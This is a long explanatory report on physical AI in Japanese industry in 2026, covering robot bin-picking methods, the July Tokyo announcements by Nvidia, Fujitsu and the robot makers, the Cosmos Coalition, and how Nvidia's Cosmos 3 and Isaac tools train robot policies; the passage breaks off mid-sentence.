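# Japanese manufacturers' AI initiatives and Nvidia's expansion in Japan, July 2026

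## What is physical AI, and how does it differ from the robots factories already use?

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses the real world and controls machines in it, such as robots, vehicles or excavators. IBM largely credits Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, with popularising the term. On 16 July 2026 Huang was in Tokyo to announce a physical AI initiative with Fujitsu, a Japanese computer-services company, and the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa Electric and Kawasaki Heavy Industries. *‘Japan’s excellence is a philosophy, a way of life’* (Kageyama, 2026) describes these three as Japan's top makers of industrial robots. News On Japan's *Japanese Firms Increase Focus on Automation and AI* listed Hitachi and the excavator maker Komatsu among the companies with new AI plans that day.

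People use the term "physical AI" loosely. Kageyama, reporting for the Associated Press, writes of robots that can "think on their own". Fujitsu (2026) defines it as AI that analyses information from the real world and turns it into physical action, which is broad enough to include a lift or a crane. Yaskawa Electric's *Consolidated Results for the Fiscal Year Ended February 28, 2026* (2026) gives a narrower, more commercial definition, in which physical AI means building AI into the company's products so that they can do jobs that have so far been difficult to automate. That definition is probably the most helpful for a newcomer, because factories automated a great deal of work long before anyone spoke of physical AI. The work they left to people mostly involves objects that do not stay in fixed positions.

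### The taught robot

Factories worldwide had five million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Japan installed 36,219 of them, 19% fewer than the year before, and fell behind the United States to become the third-largest market. In 2024 it had 9.7% of the world's stock, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025), or roughly 450,000 machines. Robots sold for physical AI are a very small share of the robots in use. Fanuc had shipped more than 1,000 robots for such uses when *FANUC accelerates Physical AI with Google collaboration* appeared in 2026.

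The typical industrial robot is an arm with six motorised joints and a gripper or tool at the end. A computer beside it, the robot controller, drives the motors and enforces limits on speed and reach. Controllers have traditionally been specific to each maker. To set up a job, an engineer uses a handheld panel to steer the arm to each position and store it, and adds commands such as closing the gripper. The controller works out the path between the stored points and repeats it all day. A fixture (a purpose-built clamp or tray) holds every part in the same place, so the arm needs no camera. Mobility Engineering's *How Physical AI Expands Industrial Robots’ Capabilities* (2026) credits this method with the reliability, speed and scale of conventional robotics, which is a fair assessment for a welding line that makes the same car door for five years.

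Engineers often need weeks to set up a robot on a factory floor, according to the American Welding Society's *Physical AI Enables Adaptive Welding Automation* (2026). They first build a digital twin of the line, a simulated copy for testing changes, and then correct the real arm's path point by point. When the part changes, somebody has to make a new fixture and teach the robot its positions again.

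Suppose brackets, housings and connectors arrive loose in one bin, and the robot has to pick them out one at a time and set each down the right way up for the next machine. Stored positions don't help, because the parts never lie in the same place twice. Factories have usually avoided this problem by having a worker or a vibrating feeder line up the parts first.

### The same bin with a camera

Many factories already go one step beyond the taught robot, using systems that are the real competitor to physical AI in jobs like bin-picking. *Pickalo* (2026) describes one such system. A camera on the robot's wrist takes a pair of images from slightly different angles, and software uses them to compute how far away each surface is. A second program compares the result with the part's CAD model, the digital drawing used to make it, and estimates the part's pose, which consists of three numbers for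 its position and three for its orientation. The system then searches a list of grips prepared in advance for that part, finds one that the gripper can reach without hitting the bin or a neighbouring part, and plans a path to it. The controller moves the arm along the path just as it would for a taught position.

The positions are no longer fixed, but a person has still decided beforehand how the robot should hold each kind of part. *Picking Bins Empty* (Töper, Yelvande and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach at Mercedes-Benz with a Fanuc arm and three car parts, 50 to a bin. An experienced user needed 30 to 45 minutes per part to mark the grips. With those grips, the robot succeeded in 99.1% of its attempts but removed only 50.9% of the parts before it got stuck, usually because the remaining ones lay against the side of the bin, where none of the prepared grips would fit. The success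 rate is somewhat inflated, since each run ended when the difficult picks began.

The team then replaced the prepared grips with a neural network, trained on cluttered scenes of other objects, that proposed grips directly from the camera's three-dimensional image. The arm emptied every bin but needed 986 attempts to pick 450 parts, a success rate of 45.6%. The rate was below 30% for the most awkwardly shaped of the three parts, largely because the network does not predict how deep the gripper should reach, and the right depth varied across that part.

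Töper and colleagues got the best results when the robot used prepared grips, which are dependable, and fell back on learned grips, which are versatile but clumsy, when the prepared ones ran out. The robot emptied every bin, and between 84% and 92% of its attempts succeeded, depending on the part.

All this was with one type of part per bin. A mixed bin is harder because each type needs its own CAD model, its own list of grips and a detector that can tell it from the rest. The team's last fallback would also no longer be safe, because it treats everything left in the bin as the target part.

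This system already uses a good deal of machine learning. Even in the version with prepared grips, the detector learned to find parts from synthetic data, which is training data generated by a simulator or a model rather than recorded by a camera. Because factories already have robots that use AI, the better test for physical AI is how much of the movement a trained model decides.

### The same bin with a learned policy

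A robot policy is the function that turns sensor readings and an instruction into the robot's next movements. An engineer can write one by hand, but in physical AI it is usually a neural network. For the mixed bin, the inputs would be the current camera images and a sentence such as "put the brackets in the left tray", and the output would be a short run of arm and gripper movements. The policy then repeats the computation with new images. It works without a separate estimate of the part's pose, a list of grips or a CAD model. If a bracket slips, the next images show it in its new position, and the next movements should change to match, provided the training data included slips.

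Such a policy usually comes from a foundation model, a large model that its developers train on broad data and that others then adapt to particular tasks. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes this adaptation at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. A two-armed robot was meant to take transparent bags, each holding a manual and a cable, from a heap in a bin and tuck them into boxes. The team started with π0.5, a foundation model from the American company Physical Intelligence. Operators wearing a virtual-reality headset steered the arms through the task while the system recorded camera images and movements. After about 900 practice recordings in a laboratory, the team made 2,535 more on the factory floor, roughly ten hours' worth, and trained the model further on those. Of the factory recordings,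 242 were made to show how to recover from a mistake such as a failed grip.

These recordings replace the taught positions, but they aren't obviously less work. The Mercedes-Benz user marked the grips for a new part in under an hour, whereas the Siemens team spent about two weeks on site for a single task, and the final success rates, in their words, "did not meet expectations". The comparison is a little unfair to the policy, because a floppy transparent bag has no fixed shape for a CAD model to describe, so the older method would have struggled with it. Even so, the Siemens engineers in Erlangen needed plenty of coding and training, which counts against more excited accounts such as the consultancy BCG's *Physical AI*, in which robots with foundation models need neither for a new job.

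Zhu and colleagues also kept much of the conventional robot cell. They used fixtures to hold the box and the bin in place, and added light panels to keep the images consistent. A person packing these bags shakes them to settle the contents, but the team dropped this step because π0.5 has no memory of the arm's recent movements, which makes repeated motions hard to learn. The usual controller still ran beneath the policy. The arms in Erlangen require 500 commands a second, far more than the operators' headset supplied, so the engineers wrote software to generate the commands in between.

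For the mixed bin, a policy takes over finding the part, choosing the grip and shaping the path. The gripper, the motors, the controller and its limits remain, and someone still has to decide what to do when a pick fails. A new kind of bracket requires new demonstrations instead of a new program, at least if it differs much from the old ones. A new make of robot may require them too. Recordings from one arm also capture how that arm applies force and responds to contact, and a model trained on them can become unstable on another arm, according to Tech Briefs' longer text of *How Physical AI Expands Industrial Robots’ Capabilities*.

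A robot arm with its gripper halfway into a bin cannot wait on a slow connection to a data centre. This is the main argument for edge computing, which means running the model on a computer in or near the machine. The Siemens team used an industrial PC with a single graphics processor. Even then, they found it essential to compute the next movements while the arm was still carrying out the previous ones, because otherwise the motion was neither smooth nor accurate.

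### Practising in simulation

Making ten hours of recordings for one task takes a lot of human labour, and a factory with several hundred kinds of part could not do this for each. Much of the interest in physical AI is therefore in having robots practise in software.

A digital twin of the bin would let engineers simulate thousands of random heaps of brackets and housings overnight, and either train a policy on them or see where an existing one fails. Toyota already simulates mass, gravity and friction to help robots handle hot metal in its forges, according to *Japan’s Market Innovators Bring Physical AI to Industries*, an earlier post by Madison Huang on Nvidia's blog. Symbotic, an American maker of warehouse robots, runs the same code on a virtual robot as on its real ones. When its engineers find a fault, they recreate it in the simulator, generate data to correct it and keep the case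 as a permanent test, Symbotic's Kuffner told TechTarget.

Engineers build a digital twin of this sort from drawings and the equations of physics. A world model serves a similar purpose, but it learns to predict how a scene will change, often as video, based on observations and actions. Given a picture of the bin and a proposed pull on the lowest bracket, it would generate a clip of the heap sliding. Developers can use such clips as synthetic data, or test a policy inside the model before running it on a real arm. Nvidia (2026) gives testing before deployment as a main purpose of the world models it wants Japanese companies to help build.

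Either way, the policy must eventually move from the simulator to a real machine, where friction, light and wear are different. This step, called sim-to-real transfer, is hard for bin picking. Töper and colleagues note that simulations still differ from reality in how a gripper makes contact with a cluttered heap. Their own system works around this by learning from its attempts on the real machine. After each attempt, it checks how far the gripper has closed to tell whether a part is still between the fingers, and it ranks successful grips higher.

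A factory can use more than one method. The World Economic Forum's *Physical AI* predicts that robots that follow written rules, robots trained for a particular skill and robots with a general model will work side by side. That seems right, if only because a robot taught fixed movements, with a good fixture to hold the part, is very hard to improve on when the part never changes.

### The companies

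Fanuc is the most purely industrial of the robot makers. Robots brought in 44.1% of its 857.8 billion yen in sales in the year to March 2026, according to Fanuc's *Consolidated Annual Financial Results* (2026). The rest came from electronic controls for machine tools, its own production machines and servicing. Yaskawa Electric is smaller, with revenue of 542.1 billion yen in the year to February 2026. Robots accounted for 247.0 billion yen of that, and motors and drives for other companies' machinery brought in nearly as much.

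Robots are a small part of Kawasaki Heavy Industries' business. The segment that includes them, along with other precision machinery, had revenue of 259.1 billion yen in the year to March 2026, about 11% of the company's 2.31 trillion yen total, according to its *Report of Earnings and Financial Statements* (2026). Aircraft, trains, ships, energy equipment and motorcycles make up most of the business.

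Komatsu makes construction and mining equipment, along with large presses for car factories. Its *Consolidated business results for the fiscal year ended March 31, 2026* (2026) reports sales of 4.13 trillion yen. Komatsu's interest in physical AI is easy to understand, because the earth an excavator digs is different every time and people may be standing near the machine.

Neither Fujitsu nor Hitachi is mainly a robot maker. Fujitsu sells computer systems and services, has about 100,000 employees and took in 3.5 trillion yen (23 billion dollars) in the year to March 2026. A policy may be able to pick a bracket out of the bin, but the production plan and stock records determine how many brackets the line needs this morning and whether housings should come first. Fujitsu supplies the kind of business software that holds this information, and it proposes to connect such software to the three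 robot makers' controllers.

Hitachi builds trains, power-grid equipment and lifts, and the computer systems that help run them. It is in the group because of its work in industrial AI, particularly for buildings, where Nvidia lists it as a user of software that interprets video for building operations. Nvidia supplies the processors used to train and run these models, along with simulation software and open models, whose trained weights other companies can download and adapt under a stated licence.

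## What was announced in Tokyo in July 2026?

The six companies made few firm commitments in July. Four of them agreed to explore business together, Hitachi committed to developing software with Nvidia, and Komatsu may not have announced anything. Noetra, a state-backed company rather than a robot maker, placed the week's largest order for Nvidia's chips.

### The visit

Huang landed in Tokyo on Wednesday 15 July. He went first to a workshop where developers were using Nvidia's open models to build robots that pick things up, according to the company's running account of the visit. Reuters reported in *Nvidia partners with Japan robotics firms on AI development* (The Express Tribune, 2026) that he also attended a Sega event in the Akihabara electronics district and had dinner at an izakaya, a Japanese pub. His guests were more than 30 executives from 16 companies in the chip supply chain,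 including the equipment maker Tokyo Electron and the memory maker Kioxia.

On Thursday 16 July, the main day, Huang had lunch with the heads of Fujitsu, Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, and the five then presented the Fujitsu-led initiative to the press. He also joined the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, at the launch of FRONTia, a government project to build foundation models for physical AI. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio sent video messages, according to the event report by GENIAC (2026), the industry ministry's generative AI programme. Noetra, which leads the project with a national research institute, said it would buy 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, a far firmer commitment than any the robot makers made that day.

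Huang also met SoftBank's chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, during the trip to discuss physical AI and telephone networks that run on AI. Nvidia posted its account of the meeting on Friday 17 July but did not say which day they met. According to SoftBank (2026), by the Monday before Huang arrived, SoftBank and Yaskawa had demonstrated, in cooperation with Nvidia, a Yaskawa system for handling objects that change shape, with SoftBank's data-centre processors as the development platform.

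The dates on the documents are confusing, mostly because Tokyo is 16 hours ahead of California in summer. Nvidia posted much of its material at 4 p.m. Pacific time on 15 July, which was 8 a.m. on 16 July in Tokyo. Its English press release about the robot makers is therefore dated 15 July, even though the dateline is Tokyo. The Japanese version is dated 16 July, and the business blogger Imaizumi (2026) gives the same date in *日立、富士通から三菱商事、三井物産までNVIDIAのフィジカルAIに大集結*.

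The later dates reflect when the news was redistributed and reported. JCN Newswire, which distributes press releases, sent out a copy of Fujitsu's release on Friday evening. It changed the date to 17 July but left "today" in the first sentence. Some Japanese trade coverage also came out on Friday, such as Cloud Watch's *富士通、ファナック、安川電機、川崎重工業がフィジカルAI分野での事業検討に合意* (2026), which correctly dates the agreement to the 16th.

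### What each company undertook

The table gives the key wording in each case. The Cosmos Coalition, which appears in most rows, is Nvidia's group of companies that contribute to and build on its open Cosmos world models.

| Company | What it announced | With whom | Operative words | Money or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu | A shared control platform for robots from different makers | Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, with Nvidia's technology | "has begun exploring" the business; "will develop" the platform; intends to join the Coalition | No sum; first phase later in 2026 |
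| Fanuc | Talks on combining its robots with Fujitsu's AI infrastructure | Fujitsu, with Nvidia's technology | agreed "to begin discussions"; intends to join the Coalition | None of its own |
| Yaskawa | A part in Fujitsu's initiative | Fujitsu, with Nvidia's technology | Fujitsu is "exploring" with it; intends to join the Coalition | None of its own |
| Kawasaki | A part in Fujitsu's initiative, chiefly for hospitals; surgical, nursing and transport robots | Fujitsu and Nvidia | Fujitsu is "exploring" with it; "plans to use" Nvidia's software; intends to join the Coalition | None of its own |
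| Hitachi | Software to coordinate the AI systems and machines on a site | Nvidia | "will develop"; "joins" the Coalition | None |
| Komatsu | AI for construction and mining machines, according to News On Japan | Nvidia | "exploring"; membership of the Coalition unconfirmed | None |

Fujitsu opens its release by saying it is "exploring business opportunities" with the three robot makers, but later states more firmly that it will develop the software and hardware interfaces for a common platform. The robot makers don't promise to build any of this. Yaskawa's vice chairman, Masahiro Ogawa, has "high hopes" for the initiative, and Kawasaki's president, Yasuhiko Hashimoto, expects it to lead to a single system covering a patient's whole hospital stay, from admission to care after surgery.

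Fanuc (2026) is more cautious in its own release, saying that it has agreed with Fujitsu to begin discussions on "potential business collaboration" and mentioning neither Yaskawa nor Kawasaki. Fujitsu writes that it will lead the discussions with the companies. So far, this looks more like three separate sets of talks with Fujitsu than an alliance of four companies, as one would perhaps expect when the robot makers compete with one another. Nvidia's account of the Thursday lunch is rather generous in describing each of the four as "announcing its commitment" to building on Nvidia's platform.

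Hitachi went furthest, announcing that it will work with Nvidia to develop what it calls multi-agent orchestration, software in which a supervising AI program assigns tasks to the programs that run individual machines (Hitachi, 2026). The two companies were already building and testing the platform in July, and Hitachi had begun talks with other companies, including leading robot makers, about taking part. Hitachi named no customer and gave no date for a finished product.

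At the press event, the executives talked about robots that could help look after elderly people living alone. Kageyama reported that they gave no time frame for such robots to arrive in daily life and had not decided whether to set up a joint venture, although one could follow later. They promised a first phase of the collaboration before the end of 2026, but Kageyama gave no details of what it would include.

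The companies are still active, however. Fanuc, for instance, reports a growing number of real installations of the physical AI system it introduced in December 2025, including robots that take spoken instructions. But that work started before the July agreement and doesn't depend on it.

### The Cosmos Coalition

Nvidia launched the Coalition on 1 June 2026, together with Cosmos 3, the current generation of its world models. Nvidia (2026) named Agile Robots, Black Forest Labs, Generalist, LTX, Runway and Skild AI as founding members. Agile Robots is a German robot maker, Generalist and Skild AI develop models for robots, and the other three are known for generating images or video. This mix makes sense because a world model needs both believable images and accurate physics.

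According to Imaizumi, members bring models, research results and evaluation methods, and in return use Cosmos 3, its training tools and computing services such as Nvidia's DGX Cloud. The July release is less specific about this exchange, stating that members "can contribute to and build on" the Cosmos platform, which Nvidia describes as a collection of open models, datasets, frameworks and software for preparing data. The release mentions no fee or minimum contribution.

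If Fanuc joined and wanted a world model for the bin of loose brackets, it might contribute recordings of real heaps, or a test that compares the model's predictions with what the brackets actually did. Nvidia could use these to improve Cosmos, and Fanuc could then adapt the improved model to its own arms. Because the Cosmos models are open, however, Fanuc could adapt the improved model without joining. Membership probably adds some influence over the next version, easier access to computing, and Nvidia's attention.

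The most useful recordings are also the ones that manufacturers least want to share. Hitachi, for example, writes in the release announcing its membership that industrial sites need closed environments to keep proprietary data from leaking. A company with this concern can still contribute evaluation methods or simulated data, but if most members contribute only those, the Coalition will improve Cosmos much less than its number of members suggests.

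Nvidia named 22 Japanese organisations that "intend to join":

- **Makers of robots and machinery:** Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki and Kubota, which makes farm equipment
- **Younger robotics companies:** Mujin, Telexistence, Enactic and Groove X
- **Vehicles and self-driving:** Honda R&D, TIER IV and Turing
- **Electronics, telecoms and software:** Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Sony Group, SoftBank, Preferred Networks and Classmethod
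- **Trading houses:** Mitsui & Co. and Mitsubishi Corp.
- **Others:** TRON, which works on manufacturing data, and AIRoA, an association for AI robotics with ties to the industry ministry

Imaizumi thinks the purpose is to give these organisations a common base of technology, data and evaluation methods on which each can develop its own products. He sees the July announcement as the start of a contest over who sets the rules for such development. That may be right in the long run, but a list of intentions is weak evidence for it. The Next Web's *Nvidia signs up Japan’s robotics establishment for its open world models* points out that nobody has disclosed a binding commitment or any money in either direction. It also gives a good reason to take the list seriously, which is that Fanuc and Yaskawa have run their robots on proprietary control systems for decades. Considering another company's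 models is a real change for them, even if they later decide against building on them.

Hitachi is the clearest case of a company that has gone beyond expressing an intention to join the Coalition. It announced on 16 July that it "joins" the Coalition, and it describes one of its tests with Nvidia as part of the Coalition's work. That test connects Hitachi's knowledge of infrastructure to the Cosmos models. The releases from Fujitsu and Fanuc don't mention the Coalition. At the end of August, Imaizumi still described all 22 as having expressed an intention to take part, and there is little public evidence that the other 21 have since joined.

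### Is Komatsu a member?

Komatsu isn't among the 22, but News On Japan listed it with the companies planning to take part in the Coalition. So did TMTPost's *英伟达与日本企业扩大机器人合作*, a Chinese news brief that appeared around midday on 16 July.

The two reports that name Komatsu may not be independent. Both list Hitachi, NEC, Komatsu and Kubota in the same order, which differs from Nvidia's, and neither identifies its source, so they may well be based on a single earlier story. Nvidia runs the Coalition and is much better placed to know who intends to join. Its list begins with the word "including", so Komatsu could still plan to join without being on it, and may have told a reporter something that never reached Nvidia's press office. Without a statement from Komatsu or Nvidia, it is safest to leave Komatsu out of the count.

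Komatsu's firmer plans for autonomous machines involve other partners. In August it partnered with AIM Intelligent Machines on autonomous bulldozers and excavators, according to RER's *Komatsu and AIM Intelligent Machines Enter Strategic Partnership for Autonomous Operation* (2026). By November it was working with TIER IV on self-driving systems for three models of dump truck, which it aims to put to work at quarries and construction sites in 2027, according to The Construction Index's *Komatsu to develop driverless dump truck systems* (2026). TIER IV is on Nvidia's list, which gives Komatsu at most an indirect connection to the Coalition.

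### Cars, banks and language models

In the same week, Nvidia made many announcements that had little to do with industrial robots. Toyota is building cars with driver assistance that runs on Nvidia's computers, under an arrangement from the year before, and uses Nvidia's simulation software to plan factory work. The bank Mizuho is planning an on-premises AI data centre that Nvidia expects to be the largest of its kind at a Japanese financial company, and Rakuten Bank will train models on its customers' transactions. According to Nvidia (2026), the Institute of Science Tokyo and SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions are using Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models and related data and tools, to make language models for Japanese users, and Sakana AI is adding Nemotron to a service that chooses between models. Nvidia also introduced Cosmos 3 Edge, a world model small enough to run on a robot's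 own computer.

### Earlier agreements

Five of the six companies appear on Nvidia's Coalition list, and Nvidia already had ties with all five by July. It had begun its expansion in Japan with computing capacity. At a summit in Tokyo in November 2024, Nvidia (2024) announced that SoftBank, the telecoms company KDDI, Sakura Internet and three other cloud providers were building data centres with its processors to serve industries including robotics.

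The industrial companies followed over the next two years. In September 2025 Hitachi (2025) announced that it had set up an "AI factory" to develop physical AI across its businesses. Nvidia uses the term for a data centre built to train and run AI models. AP News' *Nvidia and Fujitsu agree to work together on AI robots* (2025) reported that the two companies agreed on 3 October to work together on smart robots and other uses of AI. In March 2026 Nvidia (2026) listed Fanuc and Yaskawa among the robotics companies building on its technology, along with foreign competitors such as ABB Robotics and KUKA.

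Kawasaki came last, in May 2026, when it announced a development base in San Jose, California, with Nvidia, Microsoft, the chipmaker Analog Devices and Fujitsu. The base's first subject was also healthcare, so Kawasaki and Fujitsu were already partners in the field that Hashimoto emphasised in July. Kawasaki's shares rose by as much as 12% on the news, Fanuc's by 8% and Yaskawa's by 5.9%, according to *Kawasaki Heavy ties up with Nvidia on physical AI* (2026). Gains like these give a company a good reason to announce a partnership with Nvidia well before it has a product to sell.

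## How do Nvidia's models and computers make a robot act?

Nvidia supplies software and computers for the steps between a person demonstrating a job and a robot doing it, but it doesn't make industrial robots. According to Nvidia, Fujitsu's planned platform would use several of these products, including the Cosmos world models, the Isaac robotics software and the Newton physics engine. The table shows where each would be used if a factory wanted a robot to sort loose brackets, housings and connectors from a mixed bin.

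| Step | Nvidia's product | What goes in | What comes out | What the step optimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | None needed | Operators' demonstrations, video of the site | Camera images matched with arm movements | Nothing |
| Multiply | Cosmos 3 | Recordings and written descriptions | Similar clips with different lighting or surfaces | Nothing, as Nvidia has already trained the model |
| Practise | Isaac Sim, Isaac Lab, Omniverse, Newton | 3D models of the parts, robot and bin; a scoring rule | Simulated attempts, or a policy trained on them | The average score |
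| Adapt | Isaac GR00T or Cosmos 3 | A foundation model and the data so far | A policy for this arm and job | The match between predicted and demonstrated movements |
| Test | Isaac Sim, Omniverse | The policy and a digital twin of the line | Success rates, videos of failures | Nothing; engineers pick the best version |
| Run | Jetson | Live images, joint positions, an instruction | Movements for the controller to carry out | Nothing; the policy stays fixed |

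Teams can skip steps. For example, a company with thousands of good recordings may not need generated ones, and some policies learn entirely from demonstrations.

### Recording the skill

Recording demonstrations, as the Siemens team did in Erlangen, is slow, so Nvidia offers ways to produce more data from each recording. IT Brief Australia reported in 2025 that one such tool, Isaac GR00T-Mimic, turns a few human demonstrations into many synthetic motions.

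Cosmos 3 changes how a recording looks. Suppose the operators made all their recordings on bright mornings. An engineer can extract the outlines or a depth map from each clip, add a sentence describing the same bin under dim yellow light, and have the model generate a matching clip. The arm follows the same path in both clips, so the recorded movements still fit the new images. Training on the new clips exposes the policy to more kinds of lighting but doesn't teach it new ways to pick up a bracket.

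Nvidia's related inspection tool uses real images of a surface to generate examples of different defects, which is useful because a good factory produces few defective parts to photograph. Aigen, which makes weeding robots for farms, adapted Cosmos to generate varied crops and weeds, and only 1% of its training data came from the real world, according to Nvidia.

### Inside Cosmos 3

Nvidia's technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), describes a single model that can answer questions about a video, predict how a scene will change, and produce a robot's movements. Developers have mostly used a separate model for each task. Nvidia argues that this is wasteful, because a robot clearing a table has to recognise the dishes, choose its movements and anticipate the results, and all three depend on the same knowledge of how objects behave.

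Cosmos 3 is a transformer, a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens. A token is a small piece of data, such as a word or part of a word, that the network represents as a list of numbers. To understand an image, Cosmos 3 converts it into tokens with an encoder trained to match pictures with language. To generate video, it uses a compressor that reduces each square of 32 by 32 pixels, over four frames, to one token. A one-second clip of 832 by 480 pixels at 24 frames a second becomes about 2,340 tokens.

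An action takes only one token, which stands for the change between one video token's moment and the next. For a robot arm, the main part of it is

ΔTₜ = Tₜ₋₁⁻¹ Tₜ

where Tₜ is the gripper's pose (its position and orientation) at time t, Tₜ₋₁ is its pose one step earlier, and the exponent −1 means the inverse. ΔTₜ is simply how far the gripper has moved and turned in one step. The model stores it as three numbers for the movement and six for the rotation, and adds one for how far open the gripper is. Three numbers would be enough to describe a rotation, but researchers often use six because networks learn them more easily.

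This format leaves out motor settings and other details of a particular machine, so Nvidia can use it for human hands and cars as well as robots. Machines still differ in how many numbers they need, and the model handles this with a small conversion layer for each type:

z = Wₖx + bₖ

Here x is the list of action numbers, k is the type of machine, Wₖ and bₖ are a table of weights and a list of offsets that the model learns for that type, and z is the resulting token. A similar layer converts the model's output back into action numbers for that machine.

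The tokens then pass through what Nvidia calls a mixture of transformers, which has two parts, each with its own weights. The reasoner handles text and the images the model needs to understand. The generator produces images, video, sound and actions. An operation called attention connects the two parts by letting each token draw information from other tokens. The reasoner's tokens can draw only on earlier tokens in the reasoner, while the generator's can draw on all tokens in both parts.

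Information therefore flows one way. The instruction "put the brackets in the left tray" influences the movement, but a half-finished movement can't change how the model interprets the instruction. This also let Nvidia train the reasoner first and freeze it while pretraining the generator, so learning to make video didn't damage the model's language ability.

### What Nvidia trained it to do

The reasoner learns by predicting the next token of a correct answer. Its training minimises

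L = −Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, m)

where wᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, w₁ to wᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it, m is the question with any image or video, and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The symbol Σᵢ means adding up over all the tokens. L would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. In practice Nvidia also weights the sum so that long answers don't swamp short ones.

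Predicting one token at a time suits words, but images and movements are continuous quantities. The generator instead learns to remove noise, using a method known as rectified flow. Training mixes a real example with random numbers,

y = σε + (1 − σ)x

and then minimises the average of

‖f(y, σ, c) − (ε − x)‖²

In these formulas, x is the real video, sound or action, ε is random noise of the same size, and σ is the noise level, from 0 for clean data to 1 for pure noise. y is the mixture, f is the network's output, and c is everything the network may use as a guide, such as the instruction and the current camera image. The double bars with the 2 mean the sum of squared differences.

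Suppose the correct gripper opening x is 0.2 and the noise ε is 1.0. At σ = 0.5 the network receives y = 0.6, and the correct output is ε − x = 0.8. Subtracting half of 0.8 from 0.6 gives 0.2, the correct opening. When a real robot is operating, x is unknown, so the model starts from pure noise and removes it over several steps, four in Nvidia's own robot policy.

The same network can do different jobs depending on which tokens start out as noise. If the actions are clean and the future frames are noise, the model predicts what those actions will cause. If the video is clean and the actions are noise, it infers which actions would produce the video. If both are noise, it works as a robot policy, generating actions together with a video of their expected result. Nvidia trained the model in all three modes and multiplied the errors on actions by ten, because they would otherwise count for too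 little beside the errors on video.

Most of the generator's training data isn't paired with actions. Nvidia used 767 million images and 348 million video clips, then added 61,300 hours of video paired with actions. About two-thirds of those hours show people's hands, filmed by cameras worn on their heads. Only about 5,400 hours come from robots, roughly four-fifths of those from machines by the Chinese company AgiBot. The breakdown by robot includes no arms from Fanuc, Yaskawa or Kawasaki.

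Cosmos 3 comes in three sizes:

- **Edge** has 4 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, and can run on a computer inside a robot.
- **Nano** has 16 billion and runs on a workstation.
- **Super** has 64 billion and runs in a data centre.

Each model is about twice as large as the transformer Nvidia started from, because the reasoner and the generator each have a full set of weights. For Nano and Super, that transformer was Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For Edge, Nvidia trained its own language model.

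Despite this training, Cosmos 3 contains no explicit laws of physics. Nvidia warns in the model card, *Cosmos3-Edge-Policy-DROID* (2026), that objects in its videos may vanish, change shape or collide unrealistically, and that nobody should treat its output as physically accurate simulation. A clip in which a bracket passes through the side of the bin would be poor training data for picking up brackets, so the sequence also needs a conventional simulator.

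### Practice with real physics

Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, uses software from Omniverse, the company's collection of tools for building simulated worlds. The newest Omniverse libraries simulate cameras and other sensors, compute physics on graphics processors and check that 3D models are ready for simulation, according to Nvidia (2026). Another set, NuRec, reconstructs real places in 3D from camera recordings, so someone can film the factory and use the reconstruction as the background for the bin.

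The Newton physics engine calculates how objects move when they touch. Given the shape, mass and friction of two brackets, it works out how they slide and where they come to rest. Cosmos predicts what sliding brackets usually look like. Newton is therefore better for teaching a robot to grip, while Cosmos is better for producing varied, realistic images.

The 3D models of the parts can often come from the manufacturer's own drawings. According to Nvidia, the design-software company PTC introduced a way to transfer designs directly from its drawing program to Isaac Sim in March 2026, and the intended users include Fanuc's American subsidiary.

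Engineers train a policy in Isaac Lab, the part of the software that can run many copies of the scene at once while a training program adjusts the policy to raise its average score. For the mixed bin, the score might be one point for each part placed in the right tray, with a deduction for hitting the bin. Engineers usually vary the friction, object weights and lighting between copies, because a policy trained in only one simulated world tends to fail in a slightly different real one.

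This method has worked better for walking robots than for robot hands. That is changing, according to *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog that describes simulated practice at aligning gears, connecting cables and assembling small components. Nvidia released an early version of Isaac Lab 3.0 in March, which added Newton and better support for dexterous work, and launched Isaac Lab 3.0 at the same robotics conference in November (The Robot Report, *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL*, 2026).

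Contact is still difficult to simulate. The company Lightwheel is calibrating Newton so that Samsung's assembly robots can learn to handle cables in simulation, so a manufacturer with unusual parts will probably also have to take measurements and adjust its own simulations.

### Adapting a policy

The factory now needs a foundation model to adapt. Nvidia's main family of robot models is Isaac GR00T, which it introduced in 2024 (Rojas, 2026, *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*). The Japanese start-up Enactic is adapting a GR00T model for robots that help care for elderly people. A team can also turn Cosmos 3 itself into a policy.

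Many earlier policies, including the one that Siemens used, are vision-language-action models. Their developers start with a model that can describe images in words and train it to output movements. GR00T 2, which Nvidia announced in November 2026, is a world action model. It predicts future images and movements together, much as Cosmos 3 does.

Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* argues for this change. A model trained to describe a mug may not be able to predict what happens when a gripper closes on it, while a model that predicts video has to learn something about this. It can also learn from video of people, which contains no robot commands. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports that Nvidia trained GR00T 2 on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video and 23,500 hours of people steering robots. In Nvidia's tests on 72 real tasks, average progress rose from 50% to 70% as the amount of human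 video grew. This is good evidence that human video helps, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit a vision-language-action model could have got from the same footage. The drawback of a world action model is its size, because it includes a whole video generator.

Nvidia adapted Cosmos 3 to control a robot arm by training it on DROID, an open collection of about 350 hours of recordings. In them, operators use one type of arm, made by the German company Franka, to do 86 tasks in 564 scenes. The resulting policy, which Nvidia has published, receives an instruction, three camera views and the current positions of the arm's seven joints and gripper. It outputs the next 32 movements, each described by eight numbers, which cover 2.13 seconds at 15 movements a second. Training reduces the difference between the model's movements and the operators', and between its predicted video and what the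 cameras later recorded.

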